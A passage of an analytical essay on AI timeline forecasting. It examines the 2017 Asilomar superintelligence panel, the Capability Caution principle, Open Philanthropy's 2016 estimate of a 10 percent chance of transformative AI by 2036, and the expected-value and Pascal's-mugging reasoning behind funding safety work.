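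The panelists were also asked whether better-than-human AI will actually happen. The most detailed written account of their answers is *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial Intelligence*, on the Marketing AI Institute's website for marketers. Bostrom said "probably". Either Musk joked again, or the two accounts attach the same joke to different questions. The other seven said yes, and Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event could prevent it.

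The panel disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Several members thought it would take years, and others thought days. Musk said that once AI was as smart as the smartest and most inventive human, "it could be only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity combined. Selman expected AI to pass humans in different areas at different times, which makes it hard to say when the transition begins or ends. The published reports don't list who gave the other answers.

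### How the gap became a forecast

Some reports left out the starting point from which the timelines were measured. In 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), Tegmark polls the panel on when superintelligence may happen, and the consensus is "in the time frame of years". Big Think wrote that superintelligence was just a matter of when, and that "the predictions ranged from days to years".

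The nine panelists' answers in January 2017 make sense only as estimates of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, since none of them thought superintelligence was days away. Even 33rd Square reports Tegmark's follow-up remark that the timescale separates a hard takeoff from a soft one. In 2018 Hassabis, one of the nine, was still talking to Metz about using the present calm to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come".

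The misreading can shift a forecast by decades. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence five years later would have answered "years" on the panel. A reader of those two reports would think that person expected superintelligence in the early 2020s.

In Big Think's account of the panel, Kurzweil also pointed out that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. He predicted that by the time people agreed that human-level AI had arrived, it would have existed for a few years. If so, a gap of days or even a couple of years could be over before anyone agreed that it had begun. In the same account, Harris argued that a forecast of 50 or 100 years is reassuring only to someone who knows how long it takes to build such a system safely, and that nobody knew this.

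### What the panel's answers can support

The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) concluded from the panel's answers that there was apparently no longer a debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than humans, "only when". It also reported that all nine panelists said yes when asked whether superintelligence was likely, although Bostrom had answered "probably".

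The nine were a poor sample for that conclusion. Tallinn had co-founded the institute that organised the event, Musk had given it $10 million, and Russell and Selman sat on the conference's scientific committee. Bostrom and Kurzweil had written well-known books about superintelligent machines. They also answered aloud and in turn, which makes it awkward to disagree.

Sceptics were easy to find. One was Etzioni, who had been on the panel that same morning. In March 2018 he told a conference in Palm Springs that among AI scientists the case for worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

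Even a representative panel would have told us little more about timelines, because the first two questions had no deadline. A "techno-skeptic", Tegmark's term for someone who thinks superhuman AI is hundreds of years away, could consistently have answered yes to both.

The panel is better evidence of which views had become respectable. By Tegmark's account, worried researchers had kept quiet three years earlier, but now the head of DeepMind and two senior computer science professors were willing to say on camera that superintelligence was coming.

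A poll of everyone at Asilomar would have been more useful, but the institute doesn't appear to have published one on AI timelines. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents an online survey the institute ran later that year, with questions about when AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good. The 14,866 respondents it reports were members of the public who chose to take a survey accompanying *Life 3.0*, so their answers don't show what the conference guests thought.

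### The capability caution principle

Before the Asilomar conference, the organisers went through dozens of reports on AI, condensed the recommendations into a list of principles and sent it to the participants for comment. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, and all the attendees voted on each version. The institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of attendees supported.

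Asilomar principle 19, "Capability Caution", is the closest to timelines. Because experts disagree, it advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The vote on it is better evidence of expert opinion than the panel, since far more people took part and they included researchers who disagreed with Musk. LeCun signed the principles, though he had been at a 2014 dinner where Facebook's side tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI.

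A 90 percent threshold favours statements that are easy to accept, and Tegmark admits that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praising motherhood. He judges each principle by what it rules out. Principle 19, for example, rules out the claim that superintelligence is impossible.

The Capability Caution principle gives no date, but it has some bearing on timelines. Brooks's 100 percent certainty that human-level AI won't exist before 2100 assumes a limit on what AI will be able to do in 2099, so it would violate the principle, as would a claim that human-level AI is impossible. A researcher who thought human-level AI very unlikely this century could still sign. The 23 principles include no corresponding caution against assuming that very capable AI will come soon.

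## How Open Philanthropy reached its 2016 estimate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, published a detailed case for scepticism about MIRI, partly because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed its work. He had long assumed that AI researchers had good reasons for ignoring the risks MIRI described, and he guessed that they weren't bothering to spell them out. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that the reception of *Superintelligence* and then the reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that he had been wrong. He decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so the lack of endorsements was very weak evidence against MIRI's work.

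During 2015 he also changed his mind "significantly" about how soon to expect transformative AI. In May 2016 he published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also find a chance of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would find at least 1 percent.

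Both figures are lower bounds. Karnofsky gave no median date, and in a companion post he wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" (Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His estimate was consistent with either a 10 percent or a 40 percent chance by 2036. Open Philanthropy needed only a lower bound to decide how highly to rank AI among its causes.

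### What counted as transformative

Calling AI transformative if it brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
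- AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

These conditions are mostly easier to satisfy than HLMI in the 2012 sense. A machine that could do most human professions would probably meet the second condition, but AI could also be transformative while being unable to do most jobs. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It wouldn't need to cook or look after children. These other ways of being transformative mattered to his forecast because he thought some of them didn't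 require reproducing most of what a human brain does.

HLMI could still fail the second condition, which requires machines to cost about as much as workers, because the survey's definition sets no limit on cost. In a footnote to the post, Open Philanthropy called this a fairly minor discrepancy because computing gets cheaper quickly. The discrepancy matters more if the first HLMI is very expensive. Muehlhauser's version of HLMI could cost up to 10,000 times as much as a worker. At the rate of hardware progress Bostrom used, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, closing a gap that large would take about 27 years, which is longer than Karnofsky's window. Better software would shorten the wait, and a machine that expensive might still be worth running to do scientific research.

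Transformative AI can be narrower than HLMI, but its effects must be enormous. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the term underestimated how large a change it meant, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

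Muehlhauser added that the effects need not have arrived by the deadline. Developments in AI only had to have more or less locked them in, as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been locked in by 1810. This will make the forecast hard to score, because people in 2036 may not be able to tell which technology is causing a transition that has barely begun.

### The survey and the brain comparisons

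Karnofsky covered expert surveys and hardware trends first because he thought readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence. He gave them much less weight than the discussions with technical advisers that he described afterwards.

For both, he relied on the 2015 study in which Muehlhauser had tried to pin down HLMI, and which Muehlhauser updated until July 2016. Muehlhauser thought most surveys had asked the wrong people, because the respondents mostly weren't AI scientists, were mostly HLMI enthusiasts, or hadn't been selected by an objective criterion. The only exception was Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group of most-cited AI authors.

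That group's 10 percent dates for HLMI had a median of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Both fall inside Karnofsky's window, the mean by only two years. Since HLMI is usually harder to achieve than transformative AI, a 10 percent chance of HLMI by those dates suggests at least as high a chance of transformative AI. Taken at face value, these figures alone would support the estimate.

Karnofsky didn't think the survey was reliable enough to depend on that heavily. His main objection was that the respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into smaller ones that they could investigate. Their answers might be biased early because enthusiasts are more likely to take part, or late if they projected past progress forward without allowing for the growth in people and money in the field. DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab had all started since 2010, and OpenAI's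 funders had just committed $1 billion. Averaging the answers equally is also a problem because, if a few approaches turn out to be general enough to produce transformative AI, the views of the people working on them may deserve more weight.

The other standard method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and extrapolate trends to work out when that much computing power will be affordable. Trend extrapolation has a good reputation in forecasting. Muehlhauser cited a 2012 review of thousands of technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rate, but Open Philanthropy noted in a footnote that the advantage was not statistically significant after the reviewers corrected for the type of technology and the time frame.

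The hardware trend was clear enough, but estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude. One method implied that computing power equivalent to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the key date as late as 2087. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to also expected software to be the bottleneck. He was inclined to put "very little weight" on hardware extrapolation. He also warned that its rough agreement with the surveys might not mean much, because many experts had known about Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations for years and may have drawn on them in their answers.

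Karnofsky concluded only that enough computing power might already exist and, if not, had a reasonable chance of existing within 20 years. He therefore saw no reason to rule out transformative AI by 2036 on hardware grounds.

### The inventory of core open problems

Muehlhauser summed up what was known about HLMI timelines as "Very little." Few forecasters had explained their reasoning in enough detail for critics to identify which step they disputed. When Muehlhauser seemed to change someone's mind about one step, such as what past failures imply, the person's overall estimate rarely changed. This suggested to him that people's estimates had not come from the reasons they gave, and he admitted that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

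Karnofsky wanted a forecast that started from the technical details. He worked mainly with three friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were both at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Over several months they drafted a document on the "core open problems" in AI, meaning important kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. They also discussed research that might lead to progress on each problem. Open Philanthropy then brought the three together at its offices with three other early-career researchers, whom Karnofsky did not name, and all six kept refining the document.

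Muehlhauser had described a similar method for finding the earliest plausible date. A forecaster lists what current systems lack and imagines the shortest path from there to HLMI. He had used it, mostly by gut feeling, to predict that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. Karnofsky used the list to see whether anything on it was bound to take more than twenty years.

The pace of AI progress depends on how many separate insights it requires. Karnofsky distinguished "intellectual functions", such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the "underlying algorithms" that carry them out. Many people he had spoken to assumed that each function needs its own algorithm. A machine scientist might then need one method for reading papers, another for spotting important questions and others for designing experiments and handling equipment. Progress would therefore require a very large number of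 specialised insights. Other people thought the brain reuses a fairly small set of algorithms with small modifications. If they were right, a few general insights could bring rapid progress on a huge variety of tasks.

Karnofsky thought neither neuroscience nor AI research could settle the question. Much of AI's past progress had come from specialised methods, but deep learning was evidence for general ones, because researchers had used the same basic way of fitting models to data in many areas. In the main image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 percent. On a standard speech transcription test, errors fell from about 24 percent to about 8 percent between 2011 and 2015. A single design also learned to play many Atari games at about human level.

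Open Philanthropy qualified these results in its footnotes, noting that the image classifiers did poorly on pictures very unlike the ones in the contest and that DeepMind had trained a separate copy of the Atari program for each game. Deep learning had worked on many kinds of tasks, but nobody had used it to build a single system that could do a wide range of them.

Karnofsky considered it a "live possibility" that researchers would reach transformative AI by exploring deep learning further, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope and generality. He didn't calculate the odds of this, but a simple calculation shows how much they depend on the number of breakthroughs needed. Suppose such breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every 20 years or once every 40. The table gives the chance of enough of them arriving within Karnofsky's 20-year window.

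| Breakthroughs needed | If one comes every 20 years on average | If one comes every 40 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 2 | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | less than one in a million | less than one in a million |

An agnostic might consider "a few" and "many" remaining breakthroughs equally likely and, if it is a few, consider one, two and three equally likely. That gives about 16 percent with a breakthrough every 20 years and about 8 percent with one every 40. So 10 percent is a reasonable estimate for an agnostic, but the result is sensitive to the rate of breakthroughs, which nobody knew. The calculation also ignores the time needed to turn the last breakthrough into working systems, which would lower the figures, and the chance that deep learning needed no further breakthroughs, which would raise them.

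Karnofsky didn't think the list was particularly long, though he thought it quite possible that the six had missed many problems. Many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions or be solved by extending deep learning. None clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. A few, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), could turn out to be very hard and slow the field dramatically, but he saw no reason to be confident of that. He contrasted this with producing meat from stem cells, where people could already name several difficult steps, some involving slow experiments and regulatory approval.

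Failing to see an obstacle is good evidence that none exists only if the people looking would have recognised one. According to one history Muehlhauser read, the earliest AI researchers did notice that they didn't know how humans think, but most of them expected to overcome this within years.

The figure of 10 percent came from the people who wrote the list, not from the list itself. Their combined subjective estimates pointed to a probability of 10 percent or more. Karnofsky was in effect relying on a survey of six people. They had thought about the question for far longer than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but they were few and all early in their careers, and Karnofsky already knew at least half of them well.

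At least one of the group, Dario Amodei, soon took a more extreme view of how few insights AI needs. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says he has believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data, training time and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. If he already leaned that way in 2016, the group may have been readier than most researchers to believe that AI would need only a few general insights.

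### How many false alarms there had been

People sometimes told Karnofsky that he should heavily discount AI researchers' predictions because researchers had raised so many false alarms before. Muehlhauser investigated this in a second study, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, published in May 2016. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many of the best-known predictions to their sources.

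Muehlhauser found one clear period of inflated hopes for human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. Some of the optimism was real. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. But other famous examples have been exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also contained clear errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

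Herbert Simon forecast machines that could do any human work, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser dates the forecast to 1960 rather than 1965.

Muehlhauser thought the excitement of the early 1980s, which many people count as a second false alarm, was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Companies were investing in these programs, which captured a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In MIRI's collection of forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues about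 excessive expectations.

Karnofsky concluded that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one period, but he found little sign of this happening again after the 1970s. He still discounted their claims somewhat, because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he didn't think the history justified a much larger discount. His conclusion is a fair reply to the claim that AI researchers are always promising human-level machines. It doesn't show that they are good at forecasting, since false predictions would also disappear if researchers stopped making predictions. The record is also thin, since about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

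Muehlhauser also asked whether the early hype would have fooled him. He thought it might well have if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours of serious study he would probably have sided with sceptics such as John Pierce of Bell Labs. Pierce, who was not a computer expert, asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what machines would eventually do.

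A serious student might also have found Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. Muehlhauser had expected it to be poor but found it largely correct, though he admitted he couldn't know how it would have struck him without hindsight. Karnofsky was less confident, and saw a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts.

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had spent far more than 40 hours on the question. It is less clear whether the organization had avoided talking mostly to optimists.

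### What outsiders could not check

Karnofsky acknowledged that his three main advisers were close friends, were junior, and didn't represent the field. He defended relying on them by saying he knew of no other discussions as detailed as theirs that he could listen to. In the companion post he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

When it made a grant to OpenAI the following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei, by then an OpenAI researcher, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, also lived in the house. People who live together and often talk about AI are likely to influence one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, though this doesn't show that the advice was bad.

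To find critics, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations early in 2016 with AI researchers it didn't know well. It got 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. However, a few well-known researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations, like the survey that Dreyfus refused to answer, left out some likely sceptics. They were also confidential and often short. Karnofsky reported few signs that his view was "clearly unreasonable", which is a much weaker finding than agreement.

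Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could verify little of his case. Anyone could check his account of the surveys and hardware trends, but he didn't think those alone would justify the estimate. The most important part of his case came from many undocumented conversations. He hoped the six researchers would publish their list of core problems, but left the decision to them. Even if they published it, a reader would have to judge whether they had chosen the right problems and how likely each line of research was to succeed. The only ways he could think of for an outsider to come to share his view of the problems were to build similarly trusting relationships with technical advisers or to become an expert.

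Someone can reasonably make an estimate like this without giving other people much reason to adopt it. Three years later, Muehlhauser was still calling the view "very contentious". Open Philanthropy later tried what it calls an "outside view", which starts from the history of other technologies and doesn't depend on the six researchers' technical judgement. Davidson (2021) used this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. His central estimate was about 8 percent for AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave anything from 1 to 18 percent. AGI is a harder target than transformative AI, so this fits Karnofsky's figure well, but the range also fits a much lower one.

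### What would have lowered the estimate

Karnofsky had previously argued that being unable to prove a probability was tiny did not justify spending money. To show that his own estimate did not rest on such reasoning, he named findings that would have lowered it. The most important were a longer and more varied list of core problems, or lower probabilities from the advisers who drew up the list. He would also have thought quite differently if the 10 percent date in the surveys had been much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades away from matching estimates of the brain's processing power.

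Some of these tests were harder to pass than others. The two most important depended on the judgement of the same six people. The hardware test was easy to pass because estimates of the brain's computation varied so much that almost no result could have been clear. The survey was a more independent check. The TOP100 group's median of 2024 was well within the window, though the mean would have fallen outside it if it had been three years later.

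Karnofsky also compared AI with other technologies to show that he didn't give 10 percent to every dramatic idea. He gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same for a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as the leukaemia drug Gleevec. (Both figures leave out cases where AI was the main cause.)

He also argued that a transition on this scale would have precedents, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the past 10,000 years, and the industrial revolution within the past 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years works out to a 0.4 percent chance in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years to about 7 percent. Those figures cover transitions from any cause, so precedent alone is not enough to justify a 10 percent probability for AI.

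The rest had to come from evidence about AI, and Karnofsky conceded that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the probability and that trying might be futile. He thought it would take at least another six to twelve months of work to bring his estimate below 10 percent, and said he could find no solid justification for a lower figure. Taken alone, that comes close to the kind of argument he had rejected. He answered that he and his advisers had spent a long time looking for reasons to go lower without finding any, but most of that search took place in private.

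## Why a 10 percent chance could matter more than a median date

Karnofsky gave no median date with his estimate of at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, and he didn't need one. A median date is the date by which AI is more likely than not to arrive, but a funder considering safety research has to decide whether AI is likely enough, soon enough, for the research to be worth its cost. The research can be worth funding even when the funder expects AI to take much longer.

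### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose that in 2016 two forecasters both put the median date for transformative AI 40 years away, in 2056. One thinks it depends on a breakthrough that has the same chance of happening each year. A yearly chance of about 1.7 percent gives a median of 40 years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/40), which is 29 percent for 20 years.

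The other forecaster thinks of AI as an engineering project with a roughly known amount of work left, and uses a normal distribution centred on 2056 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The year 2036 is two standard deviations before the centre, so the chance of arrival by then is about 2 percent.

| Years after 2016 | Constant yearly chance | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 29% | 2% |
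| 30 | 41% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 65% | 98% |

A forecast with a later median can still give a higher near-term chance. If the yearly chance of AI is constant, a 10 percent chance within 20 years implies a median about 132 years away, in 2148. That median is 92 years later than the normal curve's, but the probability of AI by 2036 is more than four times as high. Karnofsky was therefore consistent in saying that transformative AI might well be more than a century away and also had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

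Neither curve is obviously right. A constant yearly chance is probably too high for the first few years, when nobody has anything close to a prototype. But a standard deviation of 10 years implies great confidence about the date of an event 40 years off, and the record of AI forecasting gives little reason for it.

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

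In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore catastrophic climate change.

Etzioni's question also didn't measure how likely the fellows thought an early arrival was. If each fellow chose the answer containing their median date, those who chose "more than 25 years" or "never" could have put the chance of superintelligence within 25 years anywhere below 50 percent. The average across all 80 fellows could then have been anywhere from about 4 to 54 percent.

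### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives within the next 20 years, *B* the benefit that some safety work would bring if it does, and *C* the cost of the work. Assume for now that the work is useless if AI arrives later. The work's expected benefit is then *p* × *B*, so it is worth doing when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*.

If the benefit of the work in the case of early arrival is 50 times its cost, the work is worth funding when the chance of early arrival is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At a 10 percent chance, each dollar buys $5 of expected benefit, so the funder should do the work. Raising the estimate to 40 percent increases the expected benefit to $20 per dollar but doesn't change the decision. Lowering it to 1 percent reduces the expected benefit to 50 cents per dollar, so the funder shouldn't do the work.

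Looking for an obstacle that would push the near-term chance below 2 percent is more useful to such a funder than arguing about whether the median is 2045 or 2065. Karnofsky's advisers were looking for such obstacles when they listed AI's core open problems.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper behind the Puerto Rico open letter, made the same argument without numbers. It used the comparison with home insurance that the Future of Life Institute also made. A $1,000 premium that covers a $300,000 house for a year breaks even at a 0.33 percent chance of losing the house.

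The comparison with insurance is imperfect. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so for most customers the chance of a fire is below the threshold. They buy a policy anyway because losing a house would hurt them far more than paying 300 premiums. Insurance also pays only after the fire, whereas safety research has to prevent the disaster, so a smoke alarm would be a better comparison.

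In 2016, Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff time than of money, so work on AI had to be worth more than whatever else those staff could have worked on. It had considered US policy reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky judged the stakes in AI to be so much higher that they more than made up for the work having only a 10 percent chance of being relevant within 20 years. Other things being equal, the stakes would have to be more than ten times as high for that to be true.

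He also wrote that AI would have remained an Open Philanthropy focus area, though a lower priority, even if the chance within 20 years had been negligible. The simple formula leaves this out because it counts no benefit if AI arrives later. If the work's benefit in the case of a late arrival exceeds its cost, the work is worth doing whatever the value of *p*. The 10 percent figure mattered for deciding whether AI should get more staff time than other causes that year.

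The length of the window also matters. Karnofsky considered 20 years "urgent" for a philanthropist because supporting new organisations and research fields often takes a very long time to produce results. Someone whose project would take six months could wait for a much clearer warning.

### How robust the estimate was

Karnofsky called his 10 percent figure moderately robust because he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support it. He was highly confident that his 1 percent figure would also hold up, so he called it highly robust.

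Which figure matters depends on the funder's threshold for acting. If the threshold is half a percent, even the 1 percent figure is enough, and more research on timelines is unlikely to change the decision. If it is 2 percent, the decision depends on the less robust 10 percent figure. If it is 20 percent, neither figure is enough to decide.

Karnofsky didn't put numbers on "fairly" and "highly" confident. If they meant 75 and 95 percent, a thorough investigation would have had between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of producing an estimate below a threshold of 2 percent. That is a substantial risk of being wrong, but waiting has drawbacks too. Open Philanthropy chose to start work and formally review the allocation of staff time after about a year.

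If a funder has to make a single irreversible choice and can learn nothing more, the robustness of a probability estimate does not affect the expected value. A 10 percent chance based on years of data justifies the same bet as a 10 percent chance that is somebody's best guess, provided both are the funder's best estimates. Robustness matters when the funder can investigate further or change course. It also matters when there is reason to think poorly supported estimates are systematically too high, which was Karnofsky's main worry about arguments from enormous stakes.

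### Pascal's mugging

The threshold *C*/*B* shrinks towards zero as the benefit grows. If the benefit is the survival of humanity and all its descendants, almost any probability seems high enough, even one with no evidence behind it.

Yudkowsky described an extreme case in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number takes only a few symbols to write, but it is enormous. In the same notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The victim can consider the threat extremely improbable, but the mugger can always name a bigger number, and the numbers can grow much faster than the probabilities shrink. Comparing expected values then favours paying, which almost everyone thinks is absurd.

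Some of MIRI's supporters had told Karnofsky that its goal was important enough to justify donations even if its chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging in his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, rejected it too.

In an email exchange published as Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014), Karnofsky said he couldn't confidently put the probability that the far-future argument was correct as low as one in ten billion. But he didn't accept that this meant he had to act as if it were higher. He would rather fund work in Africa, which he understood. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend the week working as a dentist.

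Yudkowsky found this much more reasonable than the position he had thought Karnofsky held, but warned that people can also use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. In 2009 he had suspected that economists understood the economy too poorly for the American stimulus plan to do any good. By 2014 he thought that if policymakers had shared his despair and abandoned their plans, there would have been another Great Depression.

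In the 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, Karnofsky had proposed a way to discount poorly supported estimates. He treated an estimate as a noisy measurement and argued that a careful donor should adjust it towards what is normal for similar projects, with a larger adjustment for a noisier estimate.

Suppose that the benefits of comparable projects follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone claims a benefit of *X* with a standard error also equal to *X*. The usual formula for combining the two gives an adjusted benefit of *X*/(*X*² + 1). Larger claims with so little support end up with smaller adjusted benefits, from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. But if investigation reduces the error on the claim of 10 from 10 to 1, the adjusted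 benefit rises from about 0.1 to 5.

Karnofsky considered his 2016 estimate different in kind from that of a Pascal's mugger, partly because it came from a long investigation that could have produced a lower figure. He also thought he could meaningfully distinguish 10 percent from nearby probabilities, since he could name equally dramatic-sounding developments that he put at 5 percent or less. Few people could distinguish one in a billion from one in ten billion this way. A later forum post, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, makes a similar point about 1 percent, which is roughly the chance that someone has red hair.

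The reply is incomplete, though, because 10 percent is the chance that AI arrives, and a mugging depends on the chance that paying makes a difference. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The 50 percent chance of hell gives the passerby no reason to believe that the stranger can change the result.

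The same problem can be hard to see when a benefit is described as "50 times the cost". Suppose a $10 million programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million if transformative AI came within 20 years, and preventing the catastrophe is worth $500 trillion. The expected benefit given early arrival is $500 million, so the threshold is again a 2 percent chance of early arrival. A 10 percent chance is well above that threshold, but the programme would then have only a one in ten million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

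Karnofsky's work on timelines supports the 10 percent figure but provides no evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. He acknowledged that his biggest reservation had long been whether useful work was possible, and that trying to reduce such distant risks "could easily be futile". By 2016, conversations about specific technical problems had persuaded him that there was a good deal worth doing.

A commenter on Thornley's post points out that small contributions can also add up. If 10,000 such programmes each had the same effect, together they would cost $100 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point if AI came within 20 years. If the chance of AI coming that soon is 10 percent, the overall reduction would be about 0.1 percentage points. Thornley, too, thinks an individual's chance of averting disaster is high enough that the objection doesn't apply.

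The objection is stronger against arguments that rely on enormous numbers of future people. The $500 trillion in the example is about $67,000 for each person alive in 2016, so it doesn't have to include any value for people not yet born.

### How much to spend, and on what

Once the chance of early AI passes the threshold, a funder still has to decide how much to spend. Returns usually diminish, because the most promising projects get money first. Suppose that after a funder has spent *x* million dollars, the next dollar brings 500/(10 + *x*) dollars of benefit if AI arrives within 20 years. The first dollar brings $50, but the return falls to $25 after $10 million of spending and to $10 after $40 million. The funder should stop when this return, multiplied by the chance of early arrival, drops to $1.

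| Chance within 20 years | Expected return on the first dollar | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.50 | nothing |
| 2% | $1 | nothing |
| 10% | $5 | $40 million |
| 40% | $20 | $190 million |

The difference between 10 and 40 percent, which didn't affect whether to act, makes the best budget almost five times as large.

The probability of early arrival can also change which plan is best. Suppose a quick research project is worth 50 times its cost if AI arrives within 20 years and nothing otherwise, while training new researchers is worth 10 times its cost if AI arrives early and 20 times if it arrives late. At a 10 percent chance of early arrival, the expected return is 5 times the cost for the quick project and 19 times for the training. At 40 percent, it is 20 times for the quick project and 16 times for the training. Both plans are worth their cost at either probability, but a funder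 who can afford only one should switch to the quick project when the chance rises above one third.

Karnofsky partly avoided this difficulty by favoring work that would be useful in many scenarios, especially getting more technically trained people to think about the risks. He also thought work done at the time was more likely to be relevant if AI came soon, and this idea later influenced research agendas and career advice.

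If some work does more harm than good, no probability is high enough to justify it. Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk could lead to exaggerated news coverage and premature regulation, and turn AI researchers against the subject.

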